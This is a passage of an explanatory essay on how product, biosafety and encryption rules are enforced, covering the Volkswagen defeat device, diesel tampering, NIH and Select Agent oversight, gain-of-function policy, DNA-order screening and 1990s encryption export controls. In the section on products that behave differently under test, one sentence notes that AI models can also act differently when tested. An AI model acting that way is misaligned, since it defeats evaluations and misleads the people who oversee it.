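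The software kept the emission controls fully on while the readings matched a test. When they stopped matching, it weakened the controls, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. Such software is a defeat device, a part or program that makes a product comply during tests but not in normal use. American and European law had both banned defeat devices before Volkswagen sold these cars.

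### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned the tests that exposed Volkswagen. It expected diesels built for the strict American limit to be clean on the road, and wanted evidence to show European regulators. It gave engineers at West Virginia University a grant of less than $100,000 to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

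In 2013 the engineers fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of analysers that samples the exhaust during an ordinary drive. They followed five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove the Passat almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between Los Angeles and Seattle.

The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on the five routes, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. On the rollers at California's state laboratory, both cars had emitted about half the limit or less. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel could comply in normal driving and that the instruments were not just reading high.

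The gap between laboratory and road emissions showed that something was wrong, but not that Volkswagen had intended it. The engineers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone. Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was technical, and in December it began recalling about half a million cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars the next spring and found that emissions on the road were still too high. They and the EPA then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, and the EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September.

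Finding the problem cost less than $100,000, but proving the breach took another sixteen months of work by two government agencies. The regulators got their proof largely because Volkswagen needed their approval to keep selling cars.

### What the fraud cost

The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and models with larger engines later raised the total to about 590,000. Volkswagen said 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, about 8.5 million of them in the European Union.

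In the United States, Volkswagen spent $14.7 billion to settle claims and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine, according to FindLaw. The settlement comes to about $30,000 for each car in the first notice. Much of it went to buying back cars, repairing them and compensating owners, and the rest to reducing pollution and promoting electric vehicles. Volkswagen also paid $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. The Clean Air Act, the federal law on air pollution, then allowed fines of up to $37,500 a car with no overall ceiling, so the theoretical maximum under the first notice alone was about $18 billion. Under today's ceiling for safety violations, a fine for the same number of cars could not exceed $290 per car.

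Europe had many more of the cars but did much less about them. The EU's research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, but no authority had followed this up and caught Volkswagen. The European Commission could not fine carmakers itself, so it had to rely on national governments. In December 2016 it began legal proceedings against seven of them, either for having no system of penalties or for not using the one they had. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018. The cars and the prohibition were nearly the same on both continents, but American regulators could threaten the company's sales and impose enormous fines, and they were willing to do both.

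European regulators have since changed both the test and the penalties. From September 2017, new car types had to pass an emissions test on public roads, with portable equipment like that used in California. Traffic, weather and hills vary between drives, so software cannot detect the test just by matching the trip to a stored pattern. The rules at first let diesels emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times, partly to allow for measurement error. Since September 2020, countries have had to check a minimum number of vehicles already on the market, and the Commission can order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 a vehicle.

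### When the product behaves differently under test

Testing a product works only if it behaves in the test as it does in use. This is nearly guaranteed for most safety standards, since a steel beam is as strong in a laboratory as it is on the road. But software can make a product behave differently during a test, and AI models can also behave differently when they are tested.

Carmakers can also design cars to pass a specific test without using software. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Several makers strengthened that side of their cars. When the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had done well on the driver's side, only one would have earned its top rating. None of these makers had broken a rule, but buyers might easily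 have assumed that a test of the driver's protection applied to the whole car.

The remedy in both cases was to test in ways the maker could not predict. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told all makers that it would add tests outside the standard schedule. But results vary more when test conditions vary, which gives a maker more room to dispute a failure.

Other defeat devices came to light in the following years. EPA reports that Cummins, an engine maker, installed them on more than 600,000 RAM pickup trucks. Cummins agreed to the largest penalty in Clean Air Act history and must repair at least 85 percent of the trucks within three years or pay more.

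### Owners who remove the controls

A car that complies when it leaves the factory may not stay compliant. Emission controls on diesel pickups can reduce power and need costly repairs, and many owners pay to have them removed or switched off. The work often involves replacing the filters with a length of pipe and reprogramming the engine's computer.

EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) was apparently the first attempt anywhere to measure such tampering. EPA staff concluded from about five years of civil investigations that owners had disabled or removed the emissions controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickups in a decade, according to DieselNet (2020). That was about 15 percent of the trucks in the relevant weight classes. The estimate covers only cases the agency had investigated, so the true number could be higher.

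Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* reports that the altered trucks are expected to emit 570,000 tons of extra NOx over their lifetimes. The agency compared this with adding more than nine million lawful trucks to the road, which makes each altered truck about as harmful as sixteen lawful ones. Tampering thus involved about as many American vehicles as the Volkswagen fraud, and probably polluted the air more.

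Tampering with pickups is also much harder to police. A laboratory that tests one Volkswagen learns about all the others with the same engine and software, but it learns nothing about the next pickup from testing an altered one. Many states do not inspect diesel pickups at all. The EPA therefore pursued the companies that made and sold the parts. These companies had to advertise to find customers, but there were many of them, whereas the government had a single target in the Volkswagen case, as FindLaw notes.

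### Standards without penalties

Since 2025 the federal government has reduced the penalties for breaking several vehicle rules while leaving the rules in place. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for conspiring to disable emission controls on diesel trucks (CBS News). In January 2026 the Justice Department halted all criminal investigations and prosecutions for this kind of tampering (Guillén, 2026, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*). The department said it was avoiding "overcriminalization" and would still bring civil cases where appropriate.

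Some existing sentences have also ended early. The law firm Sidley (2026) says it obtained early termination of probation for its client Rudy's Performance Parts, along with relief from the company's unpaid criminal fines. The government did not oppose the request.

Tampering remains illegal, and a civil penalty may still deter an established company. It is less likely to deter a small workshop that can close or declare itself unable to pay, which is the problem Becker and colleagues identified with fining bootleggers. It is too early to know whether tampering has increased. Nobody counts altered trucks regularly, so an increase could go unnoticed for years.

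Fuel economy standards offer a cleaner test of whether a checkable rule can survive without sanctions. These federal standards set a minimum for the average fuel economy of the vehicles each maker sells. Regulators calculate the average from test results and sales figures, so a breach is easy to find and prove. A maker that fell short could pay a fine or buy credits from one that had exceeded the standard. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that Congress cut the fine to zero in 2025. NHTSA applied the change to model years as far back as 2022.

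Even when there was a fine, some makers paid it rather than comply. Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler and Jeep, paid several hundred million dollars for models of the late 2010s. With a fine of zero, makers have no financial reason under the federal standard to comply or to buy credits, so makers of efficient cars also lose the income from selling credits. The Congressional Research Service says that manufacturers may now change their plans to build more efficient or electric vehicles. Later sales figures will not isolate the effect of removing the fine, because NHTSA has also proposed to end credit trading and to leave electric vehicles out of the calculation. Fuel prices and foreign regulations, which do not depend on the standard, will still push makers towards efficiency.

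Makers can still be fined for violating the safety standards, but fewer people now enforce those standards. NHTSA had 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024. Its enforcement budget for vehicle safety, excluding administrative expenses, fell from $19.3 million in 2025 to $15.7 million in 2026, according to the Department of Transportation. Makers would probably keep fitting seat belts and airbags even without inspectors, since buyers expect them and injured people can sue. Recalls are more vulnerable to the cuts, because a maker saves money by delaying one, and the recalls that NHTSA influenced in 2025 covered more than half of all recalled vehicles.

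## Biosafety rules and bans on dangerous biology

Unlike crash-testing a car, testing one vial of bacteria reveals little about how people handled the last vial or what they will do with the next. Biosafety mandates therefore rely mostly on checks of how the work is done. Bans on dangerous biology usually rely on them too, because forbidden work needs much the same microbes, equipment and skills as permitted work.

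### A moratorium that became a set of guidelines

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. This temporary ban had no legal force, inspectors or penalties, yet no breach of it has come to light.

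The moratorium was easier to uphold because few laboratories could do the experiments, their staff mostly knew each other, and a scientist who broke it would have had trouble publishing the result. It also required only a short wait, until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead in laboratories whose precautions matched the risk, while a few experiments should still wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into its Guidelines in 1976, a date given in APHL's *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*.

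Replacing the ban with a mandate made breaches harder to find. Under the moratorium, anyone who heard that a laboratory had done one of the listed experiments knew of a breach. Under the Guidelines, the same experiment may be permitted in one room and a breach in the next, so an enforcer also has to learn where and how the staff did it. But the moratorium would probably not have lasted long once hundreds of laboratories wanted to use the technique.

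### Enforcement through grants

NIH leaves most of the enforcement to universities and research institutes. Under its April 2024 Guidelines, each institution must have a biosafety committee that assesses the risk of proposed experiments and decides what containment they need (NIH, 2024). The riskiest experiments also need NIH's approval, while some low-risk ones need only a notice to the committee and others are exempt. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", and this subjectivity makes it hard to prove that a committee's assessment was wrong.

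Anyone may report a breach. NIH can then suspend or end its funding for the project and for all other recombinant DNA research at the same institution. A university could lose many grants because of one careless laboratory, which gives it a strong reason to supervise its staff. Committees must also post online the minutes of meetings held on or after 1 June 2025, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Outsiders can now read what a committee approved without requesting the minutes, but they still can't see what happened in the laboratory afterwards.

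An early case shows that a researcher can get approval for one experiment and carry out another. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university had not approved the experiment, and the Israeli hospital had approved a version without recombinant DNA. Colleagues and then a newspaper found out, and NIH took away some of his funding.

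If a university receives NIH money for even one recombinant DNA project, all its projects of that kind must follow the Guidelines, including those that a company or charity pays for, as Florida Atlantic University's *Federal Regulations* explains to its staff. A private company with no such grant need not follow them unless another funder or a local law requires it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had such a law since 1977. NIH can attach conditions to its grants without new powers from Congress, but the threat of withdrawing a grant doesn't affect laboratories that don't seek one.

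NIH is now rewriting the Guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all microbes that cause human disease, including unmodified ones, and would require institutions to publish accident reports. Compliance would remain voluntary for institutions without NIH funding. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026. The comment period closed on 19 October and the new rules would start six months after publication, so the present Guidelines should apply until at least April 2027.

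### Registering the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program enforces a law on dangerous pathogens and toxins, including those that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer them must first register, whoever funds the work. At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered, 17 percent of them companies.

An applicant lists the pathogens it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, and the FBI checks each person's records. The programme had approved 8,902 people by the end of 2024, and it refused 18 that year. A laboratory must also get permission before it sends a listed pathogen to another laboratory.

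The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, an average of less than one per institution, though some institutions had more than one. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. They look at the laboratory, but much of their work is reading safety plans, inventories, training records and proof that the ventilation works. These process checks are needed because microbes multiply. Somebody could take a few cells from a tube, grow more elsewhere and leave the tube looking untouched, so even a perfect inventory can't rule out theft.

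Inventories can also be wrong for decades. In 2014 staff clearing a storeroom on NIH's campus found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, although by international agreement only one laboratory in Russia and one in Atlanta may keep it. In 2024 registered laboratories reported nine less serious losses and no thefts. The programme attributed eight of the losses to poor record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth.

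The programme also received 273 reports of releases, which include spills, needle injuries and failures of protective equipment. None made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories sent 190 of the reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Many of the unregistered laboratories were hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which may learn what is in a patient's sample only after somebody has handled it on an open bench. Registered laboratories know what they are handling and can prepare for it, so the difference is consistent with the mandate working, but it doesn't prove that it does, because the two groups do different work and both report their own accidents.

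The programme can ask a laboratory to follow a corrective plan, suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for civil fines or notify the FBI. A suspended laboratory may store its pathogens but must stop working with them, according to *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. The 2002 law set maximum fines of $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, which have since been raised for inflation. Possession without registration can bring up to five years in prison. In 2024 the programme suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one institution for possible fines over its inventory and records. It regards the small number of problems as evidence that most laboratories comply. Missed breaches could produce the same figures, but registration is valuable enough that few laboratories would knowingly risk it.

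More recent figures cover only the number and timeliness of inspection reports. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88 percent of them on time. A 43-day lapse in government funding limited its work that year.

Proving who caused a problem can take far more work than finding it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. FBI investigators spent about seven years and more than 600,000 hours on the case. They used genetic analysis to trace the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, an army laboratory scientist authorized to work with anthrax, but other people also had access to the flask. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later concluded that the genetic evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

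Registration also depends on laboratories coming forward. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical test kits. It held containers labelled with the names of at least twenty infectious agents, and hundreds of mice. The company didn't rely on research grants, so no funder was overseeing it either. A mandate makes it easy to find breaches by registered laboratories, but an unregistered laboratory is as hard to find as one that breaks a ban.

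### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It covers any microbe or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, rather than a fixed list of microbes. Whether a fermenter full of anthrax bacteria breaches the treaty therefore depends on whether its owner intends to make a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did before it.

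The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes set up in the early 1970s that also did civilian pharmaceutical work. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some American scientists who examined the Soviet account found it plausible.

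Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility for the outbreak. A team of American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been. In 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak, the team provided proof by reporting that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

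Even with Pasechnik's evidence, the American and British governments at first raised the matter only privately with Moscow, partly because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or endanger other arms talks. Iklé had described this problem of what a government does after it detects a violation. Under a 1992 deal, Russia let foreign experts visit some civilian sites but never the main military laboratories. The United States still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

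The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, although states spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would be unlikely to catch violators and would expose secrets of its drug companies and its biological defence work. In December 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to reconsider compliance and verification, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using AI for verification.

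Breaches are far easier to find under the Select Agent Program than under the Convention, but this doesn't show that mandates in general are easier to enforce than bans. American inspectors have legal authority to enter a laboratory and read its records. A treaty that required states to handle anthrax safely, but gave inspectors no right to enter their laboratories, would have been about as hard to check as the ban.

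### The funding pause and what replaced it

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. Two groups had recently made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air, and there had been a series of accidents at federal laboratories that year. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later made exceptions for ten.

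The government can very easily find the work that such a pause covers if scientists declare it. It reads a description of every project before funding it, so NIH could search its own files and write to the institutions concerned. NIH could not do this for privately funded work, and the White House only asked those researchers to stop voluntarily.

In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause. Proposed research that might create a potential pandemic pathogen now needed a special review, so a ban had once more become a mandate. The new system reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, because officials at the funding agency first had to decide that a proposal met the definition. After that, NIH depended heavily on what grant holders told it. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In one experiment there, mice infected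 with altered bat coronaviruses became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report this result immediately, which its grant required. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

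A broader review policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

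The new policy came out on 28 July 2026 and replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or evade detection, and re-creating an extinct one. Research that only might have such an outcome can still be funded, but an independent body must first confirm that it falls outside the ban. The 2025 order's suspension of this second group continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set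 up their own review committees.

Researchers must judge whether their own proposals fall under the policy and state their conclusion in writing. Their institution certifies the statement, the funding agency reviews it, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. Auditors can compare a statement with the proposal fairly easily, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a scientist should have foreseen that a change to a virus would make it more contagious. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden result, the researcher must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. Penalties for noncompliance include the loss of current grants and up to five years without new federal money for life sciences.

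The policy also requires grant agreements to make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act. That law lets private people sue those who defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. A laboratory technician who knows about a false statement may therefore have a financial reason to report it, much like the enforcers in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. Insiders can see what happens at the bench, so they can detect violations with almost no effort.

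*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, says scientists have complained that the wording of the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research is too vague for them to know which experiments the government will refuse to fund. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

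The ban is vague partly because it is defined by outcomes rather than by the lists of pathogens that earlier policies used. With a list, an inspector knows what to look for, but a scientist can create something dangerous that isn't on it. The Select Agent Program uses a list and applies to everyone, with or without federal money, while the funding ban covers every pathogen but applies only to those who take federal money. Under the two sets of rules, a registered laboratory may keep the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, but no federal agency may pay a laboratory to reconstruct it again.

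The ban does not cover privately funded projects, even at a university with federal grants. The university must identify such projects and report them to its main federal funder every year, but the U.S. Government only encourages it to stop them. The NIH Guidelines, by contrast, bind all recombinant DNA work at such a university, whoever pays for it, so the mandate covers more research there than the ban does. An institution with no federal money has no duty under the policy, although ignoring it may count against a later application for federal funding. Congress would have to pass a law to bind these institutions.

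### The breach that its author announced

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, started a pregnancy with edited human embryos even though China's rules on embryo research already forbade it. In November 2018 he announced online that twin girls had been born from the embryos, which he had edited in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV. A journalist had reported the story hours earlier after finding the trial in a public register. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy, but the Chinese authorities apparently had not.

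In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, since the rule on embryos had no criminal penalty of its own. It found that they had forged an ethics approval. The court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

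He announced the work because he wanted credit for it, so the state did not have to search for the breach. Otherwise it might never have been discovered, because edited children look like any others and nobody would have had a reason to sequence their genes. A clinic that sold the service to parents would keep quiet. In Britain a regulator licenses and inspects every clinic that creates embryos, so inspectors enforcing the mandate on clinics can also look for breaches of the ban on implanting edited embryos.

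### Checking DNA orders

A mandate to screen orders for synthetic DNA is a more direct way to enforce a ban. Many biologists order DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Someone trying to build a forbidden virus could be working in any of thousands of laboratories, or outside a laboratory altogether. Suppliers are much easier to monitor because there are far fewer of them, they advertise openly and they have businesses to protect.

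The United States has mostly left screening to the suppliers. Many of the largest belong to a consortium whose members promise to screen orders. A 2024 federal framework required recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. This was another funding condition, so suppliers could still avoid screening if they sold only to other customers. The May 2025 order told officials to revise or replace this framework too. In April 2026 mandatory screening was still only a proposal, in a Senate bill introduced that January, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025.

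Voluntary screening puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage. They pay for software and expert reviewers, and customers who don't want to answer questions may go to a competitor that asks none. Requiring every supplier in a country to screen would remove that disadvantage within the country, though customers could still order from abroad.

A screening mandate would also be unusually easy to test. An enforcer can place an order that screening should flag and see whether the company ships it. Researchers have run such a test with the FBI's knowledge, and most of the suppliers shipped material they should have questioned. The test showed that many suppliers' screening was weak at the time, and a small team found this out without entering any premises, much as the engineers in California had done with Volkswagen's cars. A regulator could repeat the test at any time and fine the companies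 that failed.

Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench weaken this arrangement, because their owners do not have to order DNA from a supplier. The 2024 framework also covered the makers of these machines. A rule could require every machine to screen what its user asks for, and an inspector could buy one and test it. But owners would control the machines after the sale, as truck owners control their trucks, and some would try to remove the screening.

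## Encryption: the export ban and the attempts to require police access

Anyone making DNA on a laboratory bench has to buy a machine, and a regulator can find the companies that sell these machines. Encryption software can spread without being sold, because anyone with a copy can duplicate it for free and send it abroad in seconds. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The key's length is measured in binary digits (bits), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try.

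For decades the United States banned the export of strong encryption without a licence, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Since the 1990s, it and other governments have also tried to make companies build police access into their products. Such a requirement has the form of a safety mandate, although many security engineers think it makes products less safe.

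### Software on the list of weapons

Until the end of 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. A deliberate breach could bring ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Inside the United States, people could sell and use encryption of any strength.

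In 1992 the software industry negotiated a faster export procedure for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), the government could break some exported ciphers that it considered strong enough for everyday use. A separate limit applied to RSA, a method that web browsers and servers use to agree on a secret key. An attacker can break RSA by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key, so RSA needs longer keys to be safe. *FREAK Attack* (Woodfield, 2015) gives the limit for exported web-security products as 512 bits.

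Many companies therefore made two versions of their products. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days by running more than a hundred computers.

The export ban worked well against firms like Netscape, Microsoft and Lotus. The NSA could examine a program before the State Department licensed it, and anyone who bought a copy abroad could find out its key length. These firms sold under their own names, and prosecution would have hurt them far more than selling a weaker product. They complained that foreign rivals would take their customers, but they complied. For them the ban was in effect a design standard that set a maximum key length. It also weakened encryption in the United States, because Americans had to take extra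 steps to get Netscape's stronger version and most never did.

### Free software and a printed book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting email. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Programmers in the Netherlands and New Zealand helped write the second version, which used 128-bit keys and came out in 1992. They released it outside the United States, so Americans who downloaded it were importing it, which was legal.

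The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993. The breach was easy to detect because foreigners were openly using PGP, but proving it was much harder. Prosecutors would have had to show who had exported the program and that this person had meant to break the law. Zimmermann said he had not sent it abroad, and no court had decided whether posting a file on a site open to Americans counted as exporting it. In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone or giving a reason. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies of PGP already in use. The same difficulty arises with open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

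The State Department also treated printed code differently from code on disk. In 1994 it let people freely export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained the source code (the human-readable text) of several encryption programs, but it required a licence for a disk holding the same code. PGP's supporters exploited this difference in 1997 by printing the source code of a new version in books totalling more than 6,000 pages and legally carrying them out of the country. About seventy volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the text and released the program there.

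Foreign developers could also write strong encryption themselves. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote a free web encryption library that later became OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's web servers came to use. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong encryption. Some allied governments also had export controls, but these often exempted free software.

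### Why the government gave way

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that code is speech and that the government could not make people ask permission before publishing it. A federal judge largely agreed with him in 1996, and an appeals court upheld a later ruling in his favour in 1999, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew its decision so a larger panel could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the ban had been constitutional.

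President Clinton's government had already made a concession at the end of 1996, when it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. It also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let police obtain a spare key with legal authority. The government was using relief from a ban to get companies to accept a mandate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that had backed Bernstein's case, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

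New rules in January 2000 let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post free source code online if they notified the government. The court case, the industry's lobbying and the growth of foreign products all gave the government reason to loosen the export ban, so it is hard to say which of them led to the change.

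Foreigners who looked for strong encryption could get it despite the ban. But most people use whatever their software comes with, and for most of the 1990s the leading American products came with weak encryption. An intelligence agency that wanted to read ordinary foreign traffic could reasonably have considered the ban a success.

### What the weak versions cost in 2015

Many web servers continued to support the weak settings for fifteen years after the rule ended. They had originally done so to communicate with exported browsers, and many administrators never switched the settings off.

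In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. A browser begins a secure connection by sending the server a list of the kinds of encryption it supports. An attacker on the same network, such as in a café, could alter that message to request the old export version. The server then replied with a 512-bit RSA key, which several common browsers accepted because of a flaw, even though they had requested stronger encryption. The attacker could factor the key, read the traffic and insert false data.

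Factoring a 512-bit key took about seven hours and roughly $100 of rented computing. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) that servers often reused a key because generating new RSA keys takes a lot of computation. An attacker could therefore factor the key once and then spy on later visitors' live connections. Green found www.nsa.gov, the White House's site and the FBI's public tip site among the vulnerable addresses.

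Early estimates of how many sites were affected varied widely. Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* quotes a range of 5.2 to 36.7 percent of the 14 million sites with certificates that browsers trust, and the researchers published a figure of more than a third. About a tenth of the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Most of the affected sites belonged to content distribution networks, which each deliver pages for many websites, so the larger figure overstates how many administrators had made the mistake.

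Logjam followed a few months later. It was a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret key. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe how an attacker could again push a connection down to export-grade strength. After a week of calculations for one common 512-bit setting, they could break any connection that used it in about a minute. The 2015 version of the paper reports that 82 percent of vulnerable servers used that setting, which exposed connections to 7 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular.

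These figures count the sites that attackers could have exploited, whether or not they did. They still show that a government can't limit a deliberate weakness to the people it wants to spy on, because the export limit left Americans exposed long after the US government had stopped requiring it.

### The chip that almost nobody bought

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a different kind of rule, based on Clipper, a chip the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Clipper used 80-bit keys, far stronger than the export limit allowed, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. During a call, the chip transmitted an extra block of data containing an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

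Clipper was a voluntary standard, so companies could legally ignore it. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 telephones fitted with the chip, partly to create a market, but almost no private buyers followed. American customers could choose products to which the government had no key, and foreign customers had even less reason to want the US government to hold one.

The design was also open to cheating. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could replace the extra block with a false one. The receiving chip checked the block with a code of only 16 bits, so a cheat needed about 65,000 attempts on average to produce a false block that the chip would accept. Testing a telephone in a laboratory would not have revealed the cheating, because the telephone itself could be lawful. The police would have discovered it only when they tried to decrypt a call.

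The government would also have had to ban the alternatives to make the scheme work against people who did not want it. In 1997 the FBI's director supported mandatory access, and a House committee approved a bill that would have barred Americans from selling encryption without such access. Congress did not pass the bill.

### Wiretaps in the telephone network

Congress had passed a narrower requirement in 1994. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires telephone carriers to design their networks so that they can give police a suspect's calls, and records of whom the suspect called, when police have legal authority. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for a breach. The law does not require carriers to decrypt what customers have encrypted themselves.

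This mandate was much easier to enforce than a rule on software. A few large carriers handled most calls, depended on federal licences, and bought their switches from a small number of manufacturers that could add the wiretap function to standard equipment. The police also tested the network whenever they used it, because if a carrier could not deliver the calls named in a court order, the FBI knew at once which company was responsible.

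Carriers still took years to comply. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment, and regulators postponed the original 1998 deadline. Ten years after the law passed, the Justice Department's inspector general found that many landline switches still lacked a working wiretap function. But the requirement remained in force, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with ordinary phone numbers.

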